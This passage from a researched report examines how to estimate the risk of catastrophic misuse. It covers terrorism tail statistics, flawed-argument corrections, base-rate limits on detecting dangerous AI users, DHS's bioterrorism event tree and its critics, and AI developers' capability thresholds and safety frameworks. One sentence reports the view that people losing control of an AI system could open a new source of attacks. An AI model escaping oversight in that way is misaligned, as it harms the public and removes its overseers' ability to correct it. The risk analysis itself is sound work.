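| Assumed shape of the tail | Chance of at least one catastrophic attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential and log-normal curves eventually fall faster than a power law. The three curves differ most where there are the fewest data, so statistical tests could not determine which was right, but the choice changed the estimate by a factor of about three. Clauset and Woodard concluded that 11–35% was a fair range and that an attack of this size should not be considered a statistical fluke.

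They estimated α at 1.93 for attacks between different countries. A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has no finite average, so the average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as more are added. The real average must be finite because the world's population is finite, but it would depend mainly on attacks larger than any in the database.

Their ten-year forecasts depended even more on how common ordinary attacks would be. The chance of at least one catastrophic attack from 2012 to 2021 was 4–12% with about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. If this reasoning carries over to AI misuse, a tool that increased the number of attempts would raise the risk of a catastrophe even if no single attempt became more dangerous.

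It is doubtful that the method carries over. It assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as past ones and that their sizes are independent. Other statisticians criticized both assumptions, according to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), the journal's introduction to the debate. Clauset and Woodard themselves thought it would be foolish to believe the assumptions in a very strong sense, though they found them reasonable for the whole world over several decades. Their estimate also relied on thousands of smaller attacks to show the shape of the curve. They note that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, so a separate estimate of the tail for those attacks would have far less data behind it.

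### When the argument itself is wrong

An analyst may avoid the historical record altogether and argue that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of the catastrophe only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

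P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

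The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable. At that rate, a model with 1,000 calculations has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, although most errors would not matter.

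They divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Their formula is

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculations).

The model is probably the weakest of the three in a forecast of AI misuse, because an attack chain can be calculated correctly and still be the wrong model if attackers would use a different route.

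Suppose an AI developer concludes that the yearly risk is one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its analysis is unsound, in which case the risk would be 1% a year. The formula gives about 0.1%. If the developer refines its analysis and gets one in a billion, the formula still gives about 0.1%. Only better reasons to trust the analysis, or to think the risk is low even if the analysis is unsound, could bring the figure down.

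Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, greater uncertainty could lower an estimate just as easily as raise it, but when the original figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Another objection is that no argument is certain, so nobody could show that a risk is tiny. One reply is that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. Two AI risk models that relied on the same experts or test scores would not be independent in this sense.

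A harder problem is that the risk given an unsound argument is itself a guess, so a critic can make anything look dangerous by choosing a large enough number. The decomposition is therefore better at discrediting very small estimates than at replacing them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify an estimate that small, even though the disaster may well be impossible.

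### Finding one user in a million

A low base rate also makes it hard to identify the few dangerous users of an AI system. Suppose one user in a million is dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of dangerous users (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100 million users, it will flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 will be dangerous.

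Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office whose computers record a million events a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that the person in charge would soon learn to ignore all the alarms. Raising the detection rate would help very little, because nearly all the errors come from the many harmless events.

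For the same reason, developers cannot use the number of alerts to measure the base rate. If none of the 100 million users were dangerous, the detector would still produce about a million alerts, only about 100 fewer than before, and a developer could not detect that difference from the total.

The usual reply is that alerts can be checked again before anyone acts on them. If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it will leave about 98 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones. A third such check will leave 97 and 100, so about half of the remaining alerts will be right, but three dangerous users will have been missed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which fall between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A post from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends better records and more finely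 tuned detectors.

This is a good reply, but it depends on the checks making different mistakes. Three automated filters that read the same message may all misjudge the same nurse or novelist. A reviewer who can also see the user's earlier requests has new information, so they are more likely to correct the first filter's errors. The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate also depends on the response, and is high if an alert only triggers another automatic check but very low if it leads to a call to the police.

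### When the base rate changes

A low base rate may also change while analysts are measuring it, and software flaws show how quickly this can happen. On November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck's count of flaws publicly recorded that year passed 100,000, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another count reached 97,664 the next day, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

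Forecasters underestimated how many flaws would be recorded in 2026, even though flaws are frequent and organizations count them daily. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that a group specializing in these forecasts raised its figure for the year to roughly 66,000 in mid-2026, more than 46% above its original forecast. The actual number passed the new forecast well before the end of the year.

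Garrity (2026), in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, despite the decline in its longer record. An analyst who applied the older ratio to 100,000 flaws would expect 2,700 exploited ones, about twice as many as the newer ratio implies.

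In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The falling ratio therefore does not mean that attackers are less active. Some of the growth in published flaws is unrelated to attackers' activity. More organizations are now authorized to issue official records, which is why Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that some organizations have been filling in old records. Garrity warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so it is too early to know whether the latest ones will be exploited.

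Even the number of exploited flaws varies by source. VulnCheck found 495 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers found 141 in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). VulnCheck's monthly rate for 2026 is nearly five times Google's.

For catastrophic AI misuse, the numerator of the base rate is zero or close to it, but analysts must still choose a denominator, such as years, users, or serious attempts. If the number of users doubles every year and the risk per user stays constant, the yearly risk also doubles. The years before AI could help attackers may belong to a different reference class.

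### Bounds, rankings and sensitivity analysis

Some conclusions require only an upper bound on a probability, which an analyst can often set without an accurate estimate. The chance of completing a chain of steps can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one, however closely the steps are related. If every route to a catastrophe includes a step that at most 1% of attackers could manage, at most 1% will succeed. The bound may not hold if some route avoids that step.

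Lower bounds are easier to find than upper bounds, because every model leaves out some scenarios, including those that nobody has imagined. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may give lower bounds for this reason. They consider such estimates useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. The lower bound is reliable only if the analyst has not overestimated the risk from the scenarios that the model covers.

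Safeguards can also be ranked correctly when the estimates are far off. In a ten-step chain, a safeguard that halves the chance of success at one step halves the overall chance, whether that is 0.1% or 2.8%. It is therefore better than a safeguard that cuts another step's chance by a tenth, as long as attackers cannot go around it. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. They treat this agreement as a good sign, though it is a weaker one if both models leave out the same attack route.

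In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the example of skilled and unskilled groups, tripling the unskilled groups' chance at each step, from 10% to 30%, has almost no effect on the total. Reducing the share of skilled groups from 50% to 5% cuts the total from 17% to 1.7%. Research on how many skilled groups exist would therefore be more useful than more estimates about the unskilled ones.

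When inputs that all seem reasonable give very different estimates, the analyst should report the whole range. If the range is 0.1% to 3%, a developer who would add a safeguard at either figure can go ahead and add it, but a regulator with a limit of 1% can't tell whether the developer has met it.

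## What happened when risk assessment by event tree was applied to bioterrorism?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to estimate the risk of a deliberate catastrophe with very few past cases. In 2006 it completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them in the United States. Its contractor adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Two years later, a committee of outside scientists advised the government not to use the result. The dispute is the closest precedent for applying tree methods to catastrophic AI misuse.

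### How the method works for a reactor

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, laid the foundations of PRA. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and draw an event tree that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is a scenario. To calculate its frequency, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each outcome along the path, given the earlier outcomes. They then estimate the harm at the end of each path, which completes Kaplan and Garrick's triplet of scenario, probability and damage.

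Fault trees give the probabilities at an event tree's branching points. As an invented example, suppose emergency cooling fails if two pumps both fail or if the power goes out. Each pump fails one time in 20, so both fail one time in 400 if their failures are unrelated. If the power goes out three times in 400, emergency cooling fails about 1% of the time. If the pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the reactor's containment building fails one time in ten after a burst and a cooling failure, radiation escapes about once in a million years. Engineers can't measure a rate that low directly, but they can calculate it from the failure rates of parts they can test, such as pumps.

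Battelle, the research organization that did the work for DHS, described the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward" in slides attached to DHS's reply to the reviewers (DHS, 2008). Battelle kept the event trees but found no role for fault trees. This was a significant change because fault trees connect the estimate to parts that engineers can test. Without them, the probabilities in the bioterrorism tree came mainly from expert judgment.

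### What DHS built

A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on defense. DHS wanted a ranked list of agents to help officials find gaps in the country's defenses and decide where to invest.

*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' outside review, describes an event tree with 17 stages. Twelve stages represented attackers' choices, and the other five represented the authorities' chances to stop or detect the attack. In theory the tree had about a billion paths. Many ended early, so the analysts, working through one agent at a time, had about 1,200 scenarios for one agent and 193,000 for the agent with the largest tree. A typical scenario had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion, given the choice of agent, and would kill tens of thousands of people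 or more.

Accounts differ on whose judgment produced the probabilities. According to the National Academies, most of the experts worked for Battelle. DHS said that intelligence agency analysts had estimated what terrorists would do. The difference matters because intelligence analysts may have evidence about terrorists' plans, while laboratory scientists are better placed to judge technical difficulty.

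For each branch, the experts gave an average probability and some indication of how uncertain they were. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and calculated the expected deaths for each set. DHS then scaled the results so that the agents' average risks added up to 1, and reported an average and a range for each agent.

### Errors, complexity and missing units

At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. Its 2008 report, *A Call for Change*, made 13 recommendations. The last was that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

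Some faults were mathematical. The tree allowed for terrorists who attack repeatedly until the authorities stop them. If *λ* is the chance of succeeding again each time, the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is

1 + *λ* + *λ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *λ*).

With the committee's illustrative value of 0.9, this gives 10 attacks. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and Battelle's later corrected version gave 91. The committee advised removing the stage, because a first attack would change so much that none of the other estimates would still apply.

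DHS (2008) replied that only one of the alleged errors was real and that it had not affected the results. Two wrong formulas in a row for a standard sum still support the warning by Ord and colleagues that a tiny probability is only as reliable as the calculation behind it.

The committee also objected to asking experts for a range around every probability. If an expert thinks the chance of an outcome is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the overall chance is 20%, and the range doesn't change the expected number of deaths. This is true of a single step but can fail for a chain of steps, because the expert's doubts about different steps may have the same cause. Multiplying the averages then gives a figure that is too low, as it did with the skilled and unskilled groups.

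The published figures gave each agent's expected deaths as a share of the total, so they wouldn't change if better detectors cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. DHS replied that the White House official who used the assessment wanted only relative risks and was satisfied with them. But relative risks can't show whether biodefense deserves more money than protection against cyberattacks, for example, or whether the country is safer than it was two years earlier.

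The committee called the disease-spread models too detailed for the available data. DHS answered that the committee had looked at a model proposed for the 2008 update, and that the 2006 assessment had used that kind of model for only six of the 28 agents. DHS seems to have the better argument on this point.

### Attackers' choices as chance events

The most important criticism was about the 12 stages at which attackers choose. A reactor's event tree treats a pump failure as a random event, and Battelle's analysts treated a terrorist's choice of target the same way, with fixed probabilities. The committee said that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists found that one agent was ten times deadlier than they had thought, the analysts would raise its estimated death toll, but the probability of terrorists choosing it would stay the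 same in the model.

Suppose attackers have ten possible plans. Nine would kill 10 people each and the tenth would kill 1,000. If experts give each plan a 10% chance of being chosen, the expected toll is 109 deaths per attack. But if the attackers know which plan is deadliest and want to kill as many people as possible, they will choose the tenth, and the toll will be 1,000.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by some of the committee's members, makes the point with an analogy to September 11, 2001. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is partly unfair to the method. Any one scenario looks unlikely when there are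 thousands of them, but an event tree adds up the risk from all of them, so dividing an attack into more scenarios does not by itself reduce the total. The total is too low when analysts spread the probability over plans that a competent attacker would reject.

### DHS's defense

DHS replied that its experts had already taken into account that terrorists are intelligent. It said they had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before giving probabilities, so a figure of 30% could already reflect attackers looking for weaknesses. DHS also said one committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. In its report, the committee accepted that the approach could work in principle, but only if the experts had thought through the attackers' whole decision, and it found no evidence that they had.

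DHS also commissioned a paper from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who developed it into a 2010 journal article with other colleagues. They accepted that the probability of an attack depends on the defenses in place, but proposed estimating it for current defenses and again whenever those defenses change. They also argued that relative judgments are easier than absolute ones. An expert who can't say how likely a radiological attack is in the next ten years may still be confident that it is more likely than a nuclear one.

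Ezell and von Winterfeldt asked seven prominent risk analysts about using PRA and event trees for terrorism. Five, including Garrick and Paté-Cornell, agreed that they are useful. The other two had reservations about using PRA alone, but wanted to supplement it with other methods, not replace it. The poll shows that specialists had not rejected the approach, but it is weak evidence for the bioterrorism assessment itself, because the experts answered questions about PRA in general and were not necessarily familiar with the assessment.

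DHS also offered as evidence a simpler analysis, run in parallel, that scored the agents on several criteria without the event tree. It confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the ranking, though two analyses can agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions. It also suggests that the event tree's 17 stages and thousands of probabilities changed the ranking only modestly.

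### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many terrorism analysts use a shorter formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

In the formula, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticized the formula in a 2008 article. Cox and Gerald Brown, who had been a member of the review committee, summed up the earlier objections in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They wrote that the formula leaves out links between the three factors, does not show the costs and benefits of different defenses, and does not help a defender divide money well among targets.

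The links matter because attackers choose when to strike. Suppose a building is well guarded on half of all days. On those days the chance of an attack is 1% and an attack has a 10% chance of success. On the other days the figures are 9% and 90%. The average chances of attack and success are 5% and 50%, which multiply to 2.5%, but the true chance of a successful attack on a random day is (0.001 + 0.081) / 2, or 4.1%. The formula gives the right answer only if vulnerability means the chance of success on the days attackers choose, which here is 82%, whereas an inspector who tests the building on random days would measure 50%.

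Brown and Cox also describe how an estimate of an attack's likelihood can make itself wrong. Suppose a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, leaving only the third. This objection applies less to DHS, which kept its results classified, although attackers can often see the defenses that follow from a ranking.

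In another example, which doesn't depend on a leak, the defender has records of more than 2,000 attacks of two types but doesn't know that some attackers are elite and others ordinary.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

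The defender concludes from the bottom row that type A is the greater weakness and strengthens the defenses against it. But type B is easier for both groups, and looks harder only because ordinary attackers have made nearly all the attempts at it. If the new defenses push attackers toward type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The defender's figures are accurate for the way attackers used to divide their efforts, but they don't predict what will happen when attackers change their plans.

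### Does adaptation change which defenses to buy?

DHS wanted the assessment to guide spending, so an inaccurate estimate may be good enough if it still leads to the right purchase. Whether it does depends on the defense. Suppose terrorists have two plans, one that would kill 1,000 people and one that would kill 900, and analysts give each a 50% chance. For the same price, the government can either block the deadlier plan completely or halve the deaths from both.

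| Defense | Lives saved per attack, with fixed 50% chances | Lives saved per attack, if terrorists pick the deadliest plan left |
|---|---|---|
| Block the deadlier plan | 500 | 100 |
| Halve deaths from both | 475 | 500 |

Blocking the deadlier plan looks slightly better if the probabilities are fixed, but it is far worse if the terrorists switch plans. A safeguard on one company's AI model has the same weakness if attackers can switch to an equally capable model elsewhere. Adaptation matters much less for a measure that works against every plan, or for a purchase for the next few months, when attackers may not have time to switch plans.

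Attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, either of which could kill a million people. Both sides believe attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against B, which would prevent 900,000 of the million deaths, or lightly against both, which would prevent 800,000 whichever attack occurs. By a simple analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against it.

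The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work, and if so will choose one that does. Brown and Cox calculate the savings for the case in which he can investigate only B. The other rows below follow from their assumptions.

| What the attacker can find out | Expected lives saved by protecting heavily against B | Expected lives saved by protecting lightly against both |
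|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The simple analysis is right in the first row, slightly wrong in the second and badly wrong in the third. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can compare the worst cases. The worst-case expected loss is 342,000 lives with heavy protection against B and 144,000 with light protection against both. Brown and Cox recommend choosing by worst case, an approach known as robust optimization, when the defender can't determine the attacker's probabilities.

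An event tree would give the correct figures in every row if the analyst entered the right probabilities for the attacker's choice. In the second row, for example, these are 60% for B and 40% for A. The mistake is to work out the attacker's choice from the defender's information, although Brown and Cox's title blames PRA. Ezell's side could therefore reply that better-informed experts would solve the problem. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox answered that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

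### The alternatives and what became of them

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggested three kinds of model. The smallest change was to turn the event tree into a decision tree. The model would still assign probabilities to equipment failing or the authorities noticing something, but wherever the attacker has a choice, it would pick the branch with the greatest expected damage.

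Another proposal treated the problem as three moves. The government chooses a set of defenses *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the government responds with whatever measures *m* its earlier spending has made possible. For each set of defenses, the worst case is

worst case(*d*) = max over *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − max over *m* of mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)],

and the government buys the affordable set with the smallest worst case. The remaining proposal used game theory, with random variation in how much damage each attack does. The committee noted that nobody yet knew how long this model would take to run on a problem of realistic size. It also recommended red teaming to discover what analysts had overlooked, and warned that none of the models might be adequate alone.

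DHS objected that these models assume an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most harm. The US government can't always predict that, even after years of work on its own models. A realistic version would need to represent the damage that terrorists *expect* to do, and data on their beliefs are even scarcer than data on their actions. The committee accepted that its approach was very conservative and considered this good management. The approach is a reasonable way to choose defenses, but it probably overestimates the risk of each attack, unless the analysts have left out a worse one. The modeled attacker can only choose from the analysts' list, and the experiment with the car that would not start showed how easily people overlook what a list omits.

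The committee's approach also leaves the base rate of attacks unknown. It advised DHS to delete the stage of the model that estimates how often terrorists start an attack, calling it "a distracting embellishment". Without that stage, DHS can use the model to compare defenses assuming an attack happens, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is in a given year.

The model with three moves had the longest record of the three. Its developers had built more than a hundred prototypes since 2001, many for protecting infrastructure. DHS said it had already adopted several of the committee's earlier recommendations in its 2008 update and had budgeted for work on decision models in 2009, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the update's changes would alter the committee's judgment. In its public *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt the recommendations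 it considered credible and substantiated.

Later official reviews looked mainly at whether anyone used the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), these directly informed only 2 of the 12 response plans GAO examined and provided background for another seven. In some cases DHS did not use them at all. Low use does not show that the estimates were wrong, and for the two plans that drew on them directly, officials had judged them more accurate than their earlier assumptions. A separate National Academies review of risk analysis across DHS called for careful documentation, transparency and independent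 peer review.

### What AI researchers have taken from this tradition

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses the three-factor formula to organize AI policy options, and argues that AI may raise threat, vulnerability and consequence together. Because the formula multiplies the factors, raising each by half would make the risk about 3.4 times as high. The Federation adds that threat and vulnerability may become hard to separate if people lose control of an AI system, since a gap in oversight could then create a new source of attacks. Most of Cox's objections matter little here, because the paper doesn't calculate with the formula.

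*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) goes further, with a framework for assessing general-purpose AI systems. Assessors work through a list of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They rate the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 1 in 10 billion, and written assumptions would have settled several of the arguments between DHS and its reviewers. But assessors still have to judge what attackers will choose to do, so the central objection to the bioterrorism assessment still applies.

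SaferAI's cyber models are the closest thing to a working example for misuse. They show that a team can carry out such a calculation, but not that the result is accurate. They also have the same problem with adaptation, because the team estimated each kind of attack separately and did not model criminals switching between them.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) uses no probabilities. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because many accidents happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. They then look for reasons this might happen. For example, a reviewer might suspend a dangerous user's account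 a week late because the alerts go to a team that doesn't work weekends.

STPA suits the parts of the problem that a developer controls, including staff and procedures that a STRIDE diagram would usually leave out. It is less useful for what attackers do after they leave the system, and it doesn't rank the failures it finds. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting it, along with other engineering methods, to AI.

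Touzet and colleagues mainly propose combining probabilities with fixed safety limits. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five use both. Reactor designers, for instance, must show that a reactor can withstand certain accidents, however unlikely, and they also estimate the overall risk. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

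Fixed limits are particularly useful against deliberate attacks because people can require a system to withstand an attack without estimating how likely it is. But it is hard to prove that an AI system meets such a limit. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel vessel will bear, but developers train AI models on data and don't specify their behavior part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Until such systems exist, a developer can report that testers failed to get dangerous help from a model, but this doesn't show that nobody could.

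## How do AI developers model catastrophic misuse, and what can their tests show?

AI developers can't wait for proof that a model is safe before they decide whether to release it. Most use a shortened threat model that sets a limit on the AI model's abilities instead of estimating the risk. They describe it in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul.

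### From an outcome to a test

The companies follow roughly the same procedure. They name an outcome they want to prevent, sketch how someone could use AI to cause it, and look for a bottleneck, meaning a step that stops most people today. They then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would get people past that step, and test new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company strengthens its safeguards or delays the release.

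A manufacturer of safes could do the same for Schneier's burglar. Suppose few burglars know how to cut through a steel door, and the manufacturer fears that a chatbot could teach them. It decides that a chatbot crosses the threshold if it enables a beginner to cut through the door in a day. It then gives forty beginners a practice door each, lets half of them use the chatbot, and compares the two groups' results.

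The manufacturer can act on the result without knowing how many burglars there are or how often they would try, so the method appeals to people facing an unprecedented danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, however, the manufacturer has a scenario and a rough idea of the damage, but no probability. It has also tested only one branch of the attack tree, so a chatbot that helped burglars bribe the owner would pass the test.

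### Where companies draw the line

Meta starts most clearly from outcomes. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), it lists catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to each, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. OpenAI instead sorts models by their abilities. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the thresholds in California's law.

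Anthropic distinguishes known weapons from new ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, last revised in July 2026, sets thresholds at the abilities that would call for stronger protections across the industry. The table compares developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. If a developer applies one rule to every danger, the table shows that rule instead.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
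|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Substitutes for the scarce expertise needed to make new ones |
| OpenAI (2025) | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Helps experts to create highly dangerous new ones, or does the whole job without people |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Gives people with low or medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
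| Meta (2025) | Gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Uniquely enables someone to carry it out |
| Shanghai AI Lab (2025) | Yellow line: could contribute to a concrete threat scenario | Red line: could lead to an unacceptable outcome |

These lines are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's line, from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, includes expected harm, so its staff would in principle need to estimate risk to apply it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff can apply theirs by judging how much a model helps. Meta's line includes the word "uniquely", so whether a model crosses it depends on other companies' models, because a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if attackers could use a rival's model instead. If every company reasoned this way, each could release a dangerous model on the grounds that the others had.

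Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, divides the problem into the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables it. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab used this analysis to choose what to test in 18 models that are now long out of date, though the experiments mainly measured capability. No model crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line, and they wrote that any firmer claim would require detailed threat modeling.

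Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated. "Novice" could mean a lone teenager or a well-funded group of engineers who have never studied biology. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix the description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This would make it harder for developers to dismiss an awkward result by deciding afterwards that the test had used the wrong kind of attacker. The descriptions would not show how many attackers of each kind exist.

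### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They counted risk modeling as part of identifying risks, along with classifying known dangers and searching for unknown ones. The last column below gives the score of a hypothetical company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion.

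| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modeling | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, so their frameworks help least with listing the ways harm could occur. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept.

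The last column is perhaps more informative than the low medians. A company could raise its governance score substantially by copying its competitors, but even the combined best practices score only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risks may still be under development.

The assessors scored written commitments, so a company that models risks carefully without committing to it in writing would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark came from a 2025 paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the assessors. A company that disagrees with the benchmark could reasonably dispute its score. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that scored 34%.

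### Anthropic's case on chemical and biological weapons

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The August 2026 report covers events up to July 15 and makes separate arguments about two kinds of attacker.

For individuals and small groups who want to make known weapons, Anthropic's safety argument now depends on safeguards rather than on its best models being too weak to help. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. In its description of Mythos 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic treats the model as able to provide this help.

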